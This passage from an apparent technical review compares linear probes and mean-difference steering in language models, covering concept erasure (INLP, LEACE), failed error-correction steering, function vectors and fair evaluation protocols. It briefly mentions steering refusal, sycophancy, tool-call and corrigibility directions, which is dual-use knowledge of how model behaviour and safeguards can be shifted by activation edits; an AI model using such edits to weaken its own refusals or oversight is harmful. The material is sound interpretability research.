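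To delete more of the attribute, Jiang ran INLP with a limit of 100 directions in small models and 256 in pretrained ones. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 5% of the small models' above-chance accuracy. INLP removed 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%.

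Two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity showed the same contrast. INLP caused a drop of 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. These are averages over four training runs per model, and the runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure was also incomplete, since a new probe could still read parity afterwards with 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, where guessing gives 50%. Complete erasure might have caused larger drops.

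One run of a small Mamba model was an exception. After INLP deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, but the model still solved the parity task as well as before. This would be expected if a probe could read the attribute but the model didn't need it at that layer, although the model could also have used a nonlinear trace of it.

### Too much in one study, too little in the other

Jiang found that a single probe deletes too little, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that repeated probing deletes too much. Both problems arise because a probe's direction need not contain the whole mean difference, so deleting it leaves some of the attribute readable. INLP therefore needs further rounds, each of which may also delete directions that have little to do with the attribute.

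The harm from extra rounds depends largely on the number of classes. For dependencies, 19 rounds of 41 directions add up to 779, more than the 768 coordinates in the hidden states of all the models. For parity, the same 19 rounds would delete only 19 directions. The table puts both studies on Jiang's scale, taking BERT's 4.67% as chance.

| Model and attribute | Classes | Directions deleted by INLP | Accuracy lost, INLP | Accuracy lost, random |
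|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, dependencies | 41 | 779 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| BERT, fine parts of speech | 45 | 765 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| BERT, coarse parts of speech | 12 | 240 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-160M, open brackets | 11 | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, open brackets | 11 | 256 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 2 | 140 on average | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 2 | 255 on average | 0.89 | 0.01 |

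INLP gives an interpretable result when deleting the same number of random directions does little harm. That was the case for parity and for coarse parts of speech, but not for the two BERT attributes with more than 40 classes. Deleting about 256 random directions hardly affected parity but lowered Pythia's accuracy on the bracket task by 0.42, so a safe number of directions for one task may be too many for another. The safe number also depends on the width of the hidden state. In Jiang's small models, which have only 128 coordinates, deleting 100 random directions removed between 0.31 and 0.64 of the accuracy on brackets.

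Jiang's result doesn't apply to every deletion of a single direction. In the example $h = (y, y)$, the mean difference points along $(1, 1)$, so one mean projection deletes both copies. One projection is also enough for any other attribute with two values, because once the means are equal, a new linear probe can't recover the attribute from the data used to compute them. But neither Jiang nor Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tried mean projection or LEACE on parity, so we don't know whether such a small deletion would impair the models as much as INLP did. If it impaired them less, part of INLP's effect would have to come from something other than linearly readable parity.

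INLP was also likely to have large effects in Jiang's experiments because the models were trained to output the attribute it erased. BERT, by contrast, was trained to predict words, which it can do partly without information about their grammatical roles.

### Where deletion does the most damage

Jiang also compared the layer where a probe reads best with the layer where deleting its direction hurts most. On the bracket task, these were different layers in all three pretrained models. (The first layer is layer 0, and accuracy lost is again a share of above-chance accuracy.)

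| Model | Best layer for the probe | Accuracy lost there | Layer with the largest loss | Accuracy lost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.46 |

Someone who chose the layer by probe accuracy would have concluded that Mamba hardly uses the number of open brackets, even though the same edit four layers earlier cut Mamba's accuracy by almost half. This matters for methods such as Inference-Time Intervention, which also choose where to edit by probe accuracy.

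These edits deleted only one direction, so they measure how sensitive the model is to that direction. The layers might rank differently under full erasure. The largest losses also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2. On parity, the two layers were the same in Pythia-160M, and in Mamba no layer had a loss clearly above that from random directions.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it deleted 360 dimensions in each layer, compared with 17 for LEACE. The INLP result may therefore show where BERT is most vulnerable to a large deletion rather than where it uses part-of-speech information.

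### Probes that pick up correlated attributes

A probe that predicts its attribute perfectly may still use other attributes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the attribute's own coordinates are enough for 100% accuracy. It happens because training favours a wide gap between the classes as well as correct classification, and a correlated attribute can widen that gap.

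For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes a writer's gender and the second their profession. The training set has two texts by women, at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and two by men, at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates them perfectly, with the nearest texts at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ also separates them perfectly, but with every text 1.41 from the boundary, so training favors it. INLP then deletes the direction $(1, 1)$, which moves a new text by a woman from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. The writer's gender is still readable from the first coordinate, but the encoded profession has flipped.

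Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that could not have learned to use a particular attribute, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "never". Erasing negation should not have affected this classifier, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, the erasure eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, where the erased attributes were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifiers used these attributes.

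Stopping INLP early isn't a safe remedy. In a synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues stopped as soon as the classifier's accuracy dropped. By then the classifier had become sensitive to the attribute that INLP was meant to erase, because the first rounds had mixed information about that attribute with information about the task.

Mean projection and LEACE avoid part of this problem. In the example with four texts, the mean difference lies entirely along the gender coordinate because both professions are equally common for each gender. If profession and gender were correlated across the whole dataset, the mean difference would include profession, and both methods would have to remove some of it, since a linear classifier could otherwise guess gender from profession. But they delete at most one direction per class, so they can't go on to remove everything else.

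Canby and colleagues reply that this evidence covers only linear erasure, and that critics have applied it too broadly, to all edits guided by probes. In their tests, INLP and RLACE were indeed much less reliable than value swaps. They also object that earlier critics asked whether a model could be fine-tuned to use an erased attribute again, when the aim is to find out what an existing model already uses. That objection applies less to Kumar and colleagues, who kept the classifier fixed in their main experiments.

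Swapping an attribute can cause the same problem as erasing it. AlterRep moves hidden states along the same probe directions that INLP deletes, so if a probe has partly learned profession, the swap would change profession too. Balancing the training data helps with both kinds of edit. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, INLP no longer reduced the classifier to guessing.

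## When an attribute can be read but not steered, or steered but not read

In most of the comparisons so far, at least one direction changed the model's behaviour, so it made sense to ask which worked best. Sometimes no direction changes the behaviour, and replacing a probe's weights with a mean difference doesn't help. Steering can also succeed when the answer it brings out is hard to read from the hidden state.

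### A failure that a probe detects and steering doesn't correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model reasoned step by step and answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times. If it got a question right at least six times, Liu labelled its wrong answers to that question "overthinking". The label means only that the model failed on a question it usually gets right, not that it reasoned for too long.

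A probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "not overthinking". The probe identified only 34% of the overthinking cases, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 62.3%. A second probe, trained to distinguish overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

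Liu then tried to correct the failures with fixed steering, using 29 configurations on 1,273 test questions. The unedited model answered about 65% of these questions correctly. The configurations used mean differences, probe weights or combinations of up to five directions, at various layers and strengths. None reliably raised accuracy, and seven significantly lowered it. The table shows some of the configurations.

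| Direction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for the type of failure, one layer | −0.2 | No |
| Mean difference for the type of failure, five layers | −1.6 | No |
| Mean difference computed at the end of the prompt | +1.6 | No |
| Probe weights for the type of failure | −1.4 | No |
| Weights of the overthinking-or-correct probe | +1.5 | No |
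| The same weights at twice the strength | −3.8 | Yes |
| Component shared by all types of failure | −12.1 | Yes |

The pushes were strong enough to change the model's answers. The first one in the table corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong. The model had almost twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the two effects cancelled out. The same code also raised the number of borderline requests the model refused from 4 to 9 out of 50, so the edit itself was working.

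Steering may still help slightly, because a single test of this size had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small benefit. But Liu found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where nine configurations changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points, and on 300 science questions, where steering either had no effect or made performance worse.

### Is the failure signal entangled with the answer?

Liu's explanation is that the failure signal shares directions with the computation of the answer. For example, one coordinate might carry an intermediate result that later layers need, and also tend to be lower when the answer will be wrong. A probe could use that coordinate to detect failures, but adding a constant to it would change the intermediate result for every question, including those the model would have got right.

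To measure the overlap, Liu averaged the mean differences for three types of failure (overthinking, missing knowledge and faulty logic) to get a shared direction $\bar v$, and computed how much of each vector $v$ lies outside it:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert v - \text{proj}_{\bar v}\, v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The specificity was 0.119, so about 88% of the squared length lies along the shared direction, which roughly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The direction for refusing requests, which did steer the model, had a specificity of 0.999.

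The contrast with refusal comes partly from how specificity is calculated. Three vectors of equal length at right angles to each other would each have a specificity of 0.67, because each contributes to the average. Liu's original average left out refusal, so refusal would score close to 1 if it were unrelated to the failures. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's specificity fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335.

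Overlap also can't easily explain why the probes failed to steer. The probe directions for the three types of failure were much more distinct, with cosine similarities of 0.23–0.54, compared with an average of 0.82 for the mean differences. If overlap were the whole problem, the probes should have steered better. Both methods distinguished the three types about equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. The probes may have failed because their weights also include corrections for noise, which don't help with steering.

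Liu's other evidence comes from erasure. Deleting the mean difference for overthinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, the drop was 3.9 points, while deleting ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction. The erasure method is mean projection, although the paper's abstract calls it LEACE. In BERT, mean projection did more unintended damage than LEACE. A version that partly adjusts for correlations between coordinates lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which wasn't significant. Liu did not test LEACE itself.

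Liu acknowledges that the erasure result fits another explanation equally well. The direction may be part of what the model needs to reason correctly. If so, there is no separate failure signal to change, and any large shift along the direction disturbs the reasoning.

Timing may also matter. At the end of the question, before the model starts its answer, a probe predicted overthinking with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%. Much of the signal therefore develops while the model is writing, and the probe reads it when the answer is complete. Steering only when a probe predicted a wrong answer didn't reliably help either. That probe was trained on completed answers, and when Liu applied it during writing, it flagged 93% of the tokens.

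Another, simpler obstacle is that detecting a wrong answer doesn't reveal which of the other options is right. The right option differs from question to question, so a fixed vector can't supply it. At best the vector could make the model reason more reliably, but Liu's method of computing the vectors doesn't select for that.

An edit that depends on the hidden state did slightly better. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move overthinking states towards the average correct state while changing correct states as little as possible. This raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The result suggests that using a fixed edit was part of the problem, but the gain is uncertain because the unedited model's accuracy varied by a similar amount between runs. The result also doesn't show which explanation is right, since an edit that leaves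 correct states mostly unchanged could help under either.

### Using the probe to abstain

A probe that can't help correct an answer may still help users decide whether to trust it. Liu trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five simpler measures, such as the entropy of the model's predictions. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

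That is a modest gain for leaving 40% of the questions unanswered. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. Taking the most common of ten answers reached 72.7% accuracy and answered every question, but took ten times as much compute. The probe's advantage is that it needs only one answer and doesn't change it.

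### Function vectors: steering towards an answer that isn't readable

Function vectors seem to show the reverse case, where an attribute can be steered but not read. A function vector is a mean difference that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computes one by averaging the hidden states at the last token of 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average for 15 prompts without them. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states on a new prompt can make the model do the task without any examples.

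Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the answer was missing from the hidden state. Nadaf looked for the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. An answer counted as readable if, at some layer, it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the examples. Steering counted as successful if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The table shows results for 12 tasks in six models.

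| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

So the most common mismatch was the one Nadaf hadn't predicted. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B had to name capital cities, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, but the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of examples at any layer.

Nadaf's explanation is that a function vector works as an instruction, such as "name the capital", and doesn't contain the answer, which the later layers look up. This fits the finding that steering worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in late ones. It also fits the result of applying the output matrix to the vectors themselves. The 50 highest-scoring tokens contained almost no correct answers, even for tasks where steering was more than 90% accurate.

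Whether an answer counts as readable depends on the decoder. Nadaf tried two more:

- A tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate before applying the output matrix, made only one of the ten cases readable, and only just.
- A two-layer neural network, trained to predict the answer, recovered that case and four others. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, it found the first letter of a word in 91.2% of the examples, where the logit lens had found it in 8.1%.

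The network could score well just by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf trained an identical network on shuffled answers as a control and required the real one to beat it by at least 5 percentage points. For the colours of objects, the real network had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the control did at least as well, since there are only a few common colours.

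The five cases in which no decoder could read the answer are weak evidence that the answer was absent. Each task had only 60 to 95 word pairs, which is not much for training a network, and Nadaf didn't train an ordinary linear probe. Nadaf also tested the decoders on unsteered runs, where the model may not have been working on the task at all. The vector adds the task, which may be readable even when the answer is not.

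The scoring may also account for some of the gap. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, usually up to five tokens, while the logit lens reading counted only if the answer was the next token. Even in Llama's steered runs, the lens gave the capital for at most 7.8% of the examples. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the model may often have written something else before the answer.

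### What predicts whether steering will work

Nadaf found that many function vectors steer well even though applying the output matrix to them gives unrelated tokens. This casts doubt on treating unrelated tokens as a warning sign, as Liu did for the overthinking direction. The highest-scoring tokens for that direction were unrelated words such as "Knight", which Liu took as a sign that the direction wasn't connected to the output.

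A better predictor is how consistently the positive and negative examples differ. For each pair $i$, Braun compared the difference between hidden states, $d_i$, with the mean difference $v$ used for steering:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

If two pairs differ by $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, their mean is $(2, 0)$ and the agreement is 0.89. If they differ by $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, the mean is $(1, 0)$ and the agreement is only 0.45, because the larger component of each difference cancels in the average.

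Across 36 behaviours, steering moved about a third of the test answers in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved in the wrong direction.

When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the prompts used to compute the vectors, the differences agreed more closely, but steering didn't become more reliable. With each of the seven prompt formats, 29–43% of the test answers still moved the wrong way, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model represents those behaviours, and that a better estimate of the direction wouldn't remove it.

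Some of the behaviours that steered poorly still looked easy to read, because their positive and negative examples overlapped along the mean difference but hardly at all along a trained probe's direction. This separation is weaker evidence of readability than it seems, since Braun measured it on the probe's own training data, which had far fewer examples (1,000) than coordinates (4,096).

Steering with function vectors also worked better on tasks that the model could already do fairly well without examples or steering, with correlations of 0.72–0.87 in the six models. Once Nadaf controlled for the task, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt wordings barely predicted whether a vector would work with another wording.

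### Language, risk-taking and tool calls

The language a model writes in is easy both to read and to steer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) computed principal components from English and Chinese sentences and steered along the one that best separated the two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, this raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% when steering by the same amount in a random direction.

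Choosing a direction for its readability worked well in this case. With edits of equal size, steering along the principal component switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the mean difference. However, moderate steering lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 92.0% to 80.5%, largely because some outputs no longer contained a valid answer, and strong steering left no valid answers.

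An experiment on risk-taking found the opposite, an attribute that could be read but not steered. People often bet differently depending on whether an earlier loss is settled or could still be recovered. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) computed the difference between Gemma 3 4B's mean activations for settled and open outcomes. This direction ranked 91.1% of held-out pairs correctly, but when they steered along it, the median change in the model's bets was zero. Steering either way slightly raised the average bet, whereas a direction that controlled risk-taking should raise bets one way and lower them the other. Walsh and Barkett steered only one layer, at the last token, so another site might have worked. The model's bets also may not depend on the distinction, since unsteered models didn't reproduce the human pattern either.

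With tool calls, the form of the edit can matter as much as the direction. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), adding a vector raised Qwen3-4B's tool-call rate to 82% of prompts. Clamping, which fixes the hidden state's projection onto the direction at a chosen value, raised it only from 1% to 16%. In Gemma-4-E4B, clamping raised the rate from 1% to 100%. Someone who had tested only clamping on Qwen might have concluded that the direction had little influence.

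Whether steering can test a probe also depends on which attribute the probe reads. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes two probes, one for whether the model will call a tool and one for whether it needs to. Steering along the first changed the model's decisions. The paper doesn't test steering along the second, because no output shows directly whether the model recognises the need, so the evidence for that probe is only correlational.

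*ASA* (2026) reports that a probe could detect almost perfectly whether a request required a tool, but the model still didn't reliably start a call, which requires an exact string and correctly formatted data. A direction can, however, work in a language it wasn't derived from. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) reduced unsafe tool calls in Arabic by 21.95 percentage points with a direction averaged over examples in five other languages.

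## How to compare the two fairly

Few comparisons so far isolate what a probe contributes. FLORAIN, for instance, uses no probe, but it also differs from Inference-Time Intervention in where it edits, how it edits and how it is tuned. A fair comparison takes ten steps, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| Step | What to do | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether the edit should explain the model or change its behaviour | Judging an edit by the wrong standard |
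| 2 | Give both methods the same labels and texts | Crediting a method for its data |
| 3 | Change only one of site, direction, strength and form of edit at a time | Crediting the probe for some other difference |
| 4 | Read and edit the same vector | Editing something other than what the probe read |
| 5 | Tune both methods equally, on separate data | Rewarding the method that had more tries |
| 6 | Compare at equal side effect | Mistaking a stronger edit for a better one |
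| 7 | Add random controls, matched in number of directions and in variance | Mistaking general damage for a specific effect |
| 8 | Report target effect, task accuracy and fluency | Overlooking the cost of a large effect |
| 9 | Check the edit with validation probes that neither method has used | Letting a method grade itself |
| 10 | Repeat across layers, attributes and models, with intervals | Generalising from one lucky case |

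### The question, the data and the difference under test

An edit meant to explain a model can be informative even if it ruins the output, but one meant to change behaviour has to leave the model useful and compete with a prompt that asks for the behaviour. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that prompting gave a better balance between producing the intended behaviour and keeping the text coherent than any edit they tried.

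Bhalla and colleagues trained probes and computed mean differences from the same 200 pairs of sentences, on topics such as coffee and chess, in four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3. Every probe was 100% accurate on training and test sentences, but edits along either kind of direction had to be large before the model reliably mentioned the topic. They suspect that both methods had picked up accidental patterns in the sentences. Using the same data keeps either method from winning because it had better examples, but it can't reveal a flaw that affects both. Test sentences from the same source won't reveal it either, so at least some should come from elsewhere.

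Both methods should also use the same token positions. In these experiments, mean differences worked much better when averaged over all the tokens in a sentence than when taken from the last token alone. If the probe used only the last token and the mean difference used all of them, the results would partly reflect the choice of positions.

A crossed design is the most informative for the third step. To study Inference-Time Intervention, we could choose the attention heads by either their probe accuracy or their effect on the output, then shift their activations along either the probe weights or the mean difference. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of the choice of heads from that of the direction, and show whether the better direction depends on which heads we choose.

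### Reading and editing the same vector

A probe and an edit can act on different vectors without anyone noticing, because software for different models exports hidden states at different points. Jiang found that a Mamba block returns its own output separately from the running total, which doesn't yet include that output. A probe trained on the total alone is therefore one block behind. The total differed from the true hidden state by 31% of that state's length in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end.

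In Pythia, the standard export returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation. A probe trained on that state reads a normalised vector, while an edit to the last block's output changes an unnormalised one. Jiang avoids this mismatch by using the same code to read and write the state after each block.

### Equal tuning on separate data

Both methods should get the same number of tries at finding a good setting, since a method can look better just because someone tried more settings. If all the settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 3 will score 0.85 too high on average, and the best of 29 about 2.0 too high. Measuring the chosen setting again on new data removes this bias, but the number of tries should still be equal because a wider search also has a better chance of finding a setting that really is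 good.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, separates tuning from testing particularly strictly. The study steers four chat models along mean differences for seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy. One part of the data serves to compute the directions, a second to choose the layer and strength, and a third to test the result. Raj chooses the layer by its effect on behaviour, then takes the strength with the largest effect that satisfies

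$$\min_k \; \text{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, $\text{LCB}_{95}$ is its lower 95% confidence bound, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss that Raj will accept. The three benchmarks cover academic knowledge, science questions and everyday situations. After this choice, nothing about the edit changes, even if it fails the final test.

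The edits' effects on behaviour carried over very well to new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The limits on lost accuracy were harder to meet. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen edits still had a reliable effect and stayed within the limit on new data. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

Some edits may fail the 1-point budget because the benchmarks are small, so a strict budget needs a large test set. For example, if an edit corrects 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark and makes another 4% wrong, accuracy doesn't change. But the standard error is about 0.7 points, which puts the lower end of a 95% interval at about −1.4, and the edit fails.

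Raj didn't test probe weights, but a comparison could put both directions through this procedure with the same budgets.

### How the set-up can change a ranking

On AxBench, features from sparse autoencoders steered models less well than the mean difference did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in AxBench. On several sets of topics, the autoencoders scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. These scores were higher than those of the simple baselines but lower than those of prompting.

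AxBench started from a feature's existing description and tested whether the feature could steer the model towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, excluded tags with too few posts and features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each feature, they chose the steering strength from 20 candidates by cross-validation on 20 instructions, whereas AxBench used ten instructions.

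The new procedure seems to find better features. The features it selected steered better than randomly chosen ones, even with their old descriptions. But the tags also seem to be easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands these simpler tags better.

Only prompting and a random sample of the old autoencoder features were rerun. The scores for LoRA and the other baselines come from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers (20 and 31 instead of 17 and 32). Keeping the best pairs also favours the autoencoder, because it drops topics for which the autoencoder has no good feature, and no topics were selected to suit the mean difference. To find out which method steers better, we would need to compute mean differences and train probes on the same tagged posts, then steer towards the same topics at the same layers.

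### Comparing at equal side effect

Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Suppose we test directions A and B at two strengths:

| Direction | Strength | KL on neutral text | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.09 | 2.4 |

At strength 0.1, B has a larger effect than A (1.2 against 1.0), but also more than twice the KL divergence on neutral text. To compare them fairly, we need A's effect at a KL of 0.0225, which lies between the two values we measured.

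KL is zero when there is no edit and can't go below zero, so for a small push it grows with the square of the strength. Its square root therefore grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Sadeghi and Becker use this to interpolate between two measured points:

$$S(K) = S_1 + (S_2 - S_1)\,\frac{\sqrt{K} - \sqrt{K_1}}{\sqrt{K_2} - \sqrt{K_1}}$$

For direction A, the square roots of the two KL values are 0.1 and 0.2, and the square root of 0.0225 is 0.15. A's effect at that KL is therefore

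$$1.0 + (2.0 - 1.0)\,\frac{0.15 - 0.1}{0.2 - 0.1} = 1.5$$

At equal side effect, A has a larger effect than the other method, 1.5 compared with 1.2. Interpolating in KL itself would have given 1.42 for A, which is too low if A's effect grows in proportion to its strength.

Bhalla and colleagues instead matched the size of the edit, measured as $\lVert h' - h \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$. This prevents a method from coming out ahead just by making a larger edit, but it would still have favoured B at strength 0.1.

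The ranking can also depend on how large a side effect we allow. Sadeghi and Becker therefore rechecked their results with side-effect budgets from a quarter to four times the original. The best steering direction stayed at $\lambda = 3\tau$ or above in all six combinations of model and attribute.

Two edits with equal KL on neutral text can still damage the task by different amounts. Suppose a coordinate holds intermediate results that later layers use only for arithmetic. Changing it would barely raise the KL on neutral text but could ruin answers to arithmetic questions.

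A comparison should also measure KL and accuracy on the task itself over complete answers. Sadeghi and Becker measured KL only for the next token after each of 200 neutral sentences, so they could miss errors that appear later in an answer. If an edit gave every token a 1% chance of sending the text off course, 87% of 200-token answers would go wrong at some point. Raj used three benchmarks to limit the strength of the edits, which could still damage abilities those benchmarks don't test.

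### Random controls

Raj compares each steering direction with three kinds of control:

- A random direction of the same length tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect.
- A direction computed after shuffling the labels tests whether the labels matter, or only the texts and the procedure.
- A control direction with the same KL divergence on unrelated text tests whether the effect comes from general disturbance.

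The mean differences clearly outperformed all three.

A control for an erasure method should delete the same number of directions as the method does. The hidden states should also vary as much along the control's directions as along the method's, because deleting a direction along which they hardly vary changes very little, whatever the direction represents.

Training a probe can accidentally produce a direction that lies almost entirely along a coordinate that barely changes. Researchers often train probes on coordinates rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, then divide each weight by the coordinate's original standard deviation to convert it back. If two coordinates have equal weights before this conversion but original standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the second ends up with 100 times the weight of the first.

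Jiang found a case like this in a pretrained Mamba model. In most other cases, hidden states varied tens of times as much along the probe's direction as along a random one. For parity in Mamba, they varied about equally along both, and deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. That small loss doesn't show that the model could do without parity information. Jiang disregards single-direction deletions if the variance along the deleted direction is less than three times that along a random one.

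### Measuring the effect in the right setting

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) proposes four criteria for measuring the effect of steering. The test should use open-ended text, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unedited model as a baseline.

One example shows why it matters to test steering on open-ended text. Llama 2 was steered towards corrigibility and asked whether it authorised a change to make its speech more formal. When the question listed "yes" and "no" as options, the model said yes. Without the options, it answered that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

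Another example shows why the probabilities are worth checking. A model steered towards preferring immediate rewards was asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The words "immediate" and "latter" each had a 0.39 probability of coming next, so a single sampled answer could have made the edit look like a success or a failure.

For their own measure, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the behaviour and one showing the opposite. They put the log-likelihoods of the continuations on a common scale and measured how the edit changed each one. They focused on the examples where the unedited model was furthest from the wanted preference, because an edit can improve little where the model already behaves as intended.

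On the hardest quarter of examples, Inference-Time Intervention, which uses a probe, raised the score of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of untruthful ones by 0.08. The corresponding changes for Contrastive Activation Addition, steering away from hallucination, were 0.03 and 0.04. Even with a better measure, skipping the third step makes it unclear whether the probe caused the difference, because the two methods also differ in site, strength and training data, and both push along mean differences.

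Measuring the two changes separately shows effects that a single score would hide. Steering towards immediate rewards lowered the score of the opposite answers by 0.05, but it also lowered the score of the wanted answers by 0.02. Making bad answers less likely might be enough for reducing toxic text, but it might not be enough for other purposes.

Fluency and relevance need their own measure, ideally at several editing strengths. Bhalla and colleagues plot the coherence of the text against how often it mentions the topic, which shows how much coherence is lost as mentions increase. They count a mention as a success, so success rate alone would have given a high score to one method that, at high strengths, produced little besides the word "Yoga" repeated.

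### Who judges the edit

A probe used to score edits may give higher scores to edits made with another probe, even if the two were trained on separate data. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the best probe has weights $(1, -0.8)$ and the mean difference is $(1, 0)$. Another good probe, trained on new examples, would have nearly the same weights. A push of length 1 along those weights raises the second probe's score by about 1.28, while the same push along the mean difference raises it by about 1. But if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the push along the mean difference has the larger effect on the output, because it moves that coordinate by 1 rather than 0.78.

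Validation probes are good for checking whether an edit has changed the encoding, but they can't show which direction steers better. They should include both a linear and a nonlinear probe and, after an erasure, a probe refitted on the edited states.

Judging by the output has the opposite bias, because it favours edits designed or trained to change it. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, the most successful edits generally came from the logit lens and tuned lens, which identify each topic with tokens in the vocabulary. To make the model mention yoga, they raise the score of the token "yoga", and the test checks whether the word appears. This method couldn't make the model write in French, because no small set of tokens stands for the language. A fairer test would measure something the edit didn't directly target, such as whether a text about yoga makes sense without the word.

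When a language model rates the texts, people should check a sample of its ratings without knowing which method produced each text. Bhalla and colleagues did this for 100 outputs per model and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 between the judge's coherence ratings and people's. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge had given several texts a concept score of 0 even though they were about that concept or a closely related one. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

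RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's answers to test whether an edit can change one attribute of a thing without changing its others. For example, if an edit transfers the continent from a text about Tokyo to one about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. One score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, another measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is their average. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, so readers need both scores to interpret the result.

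### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

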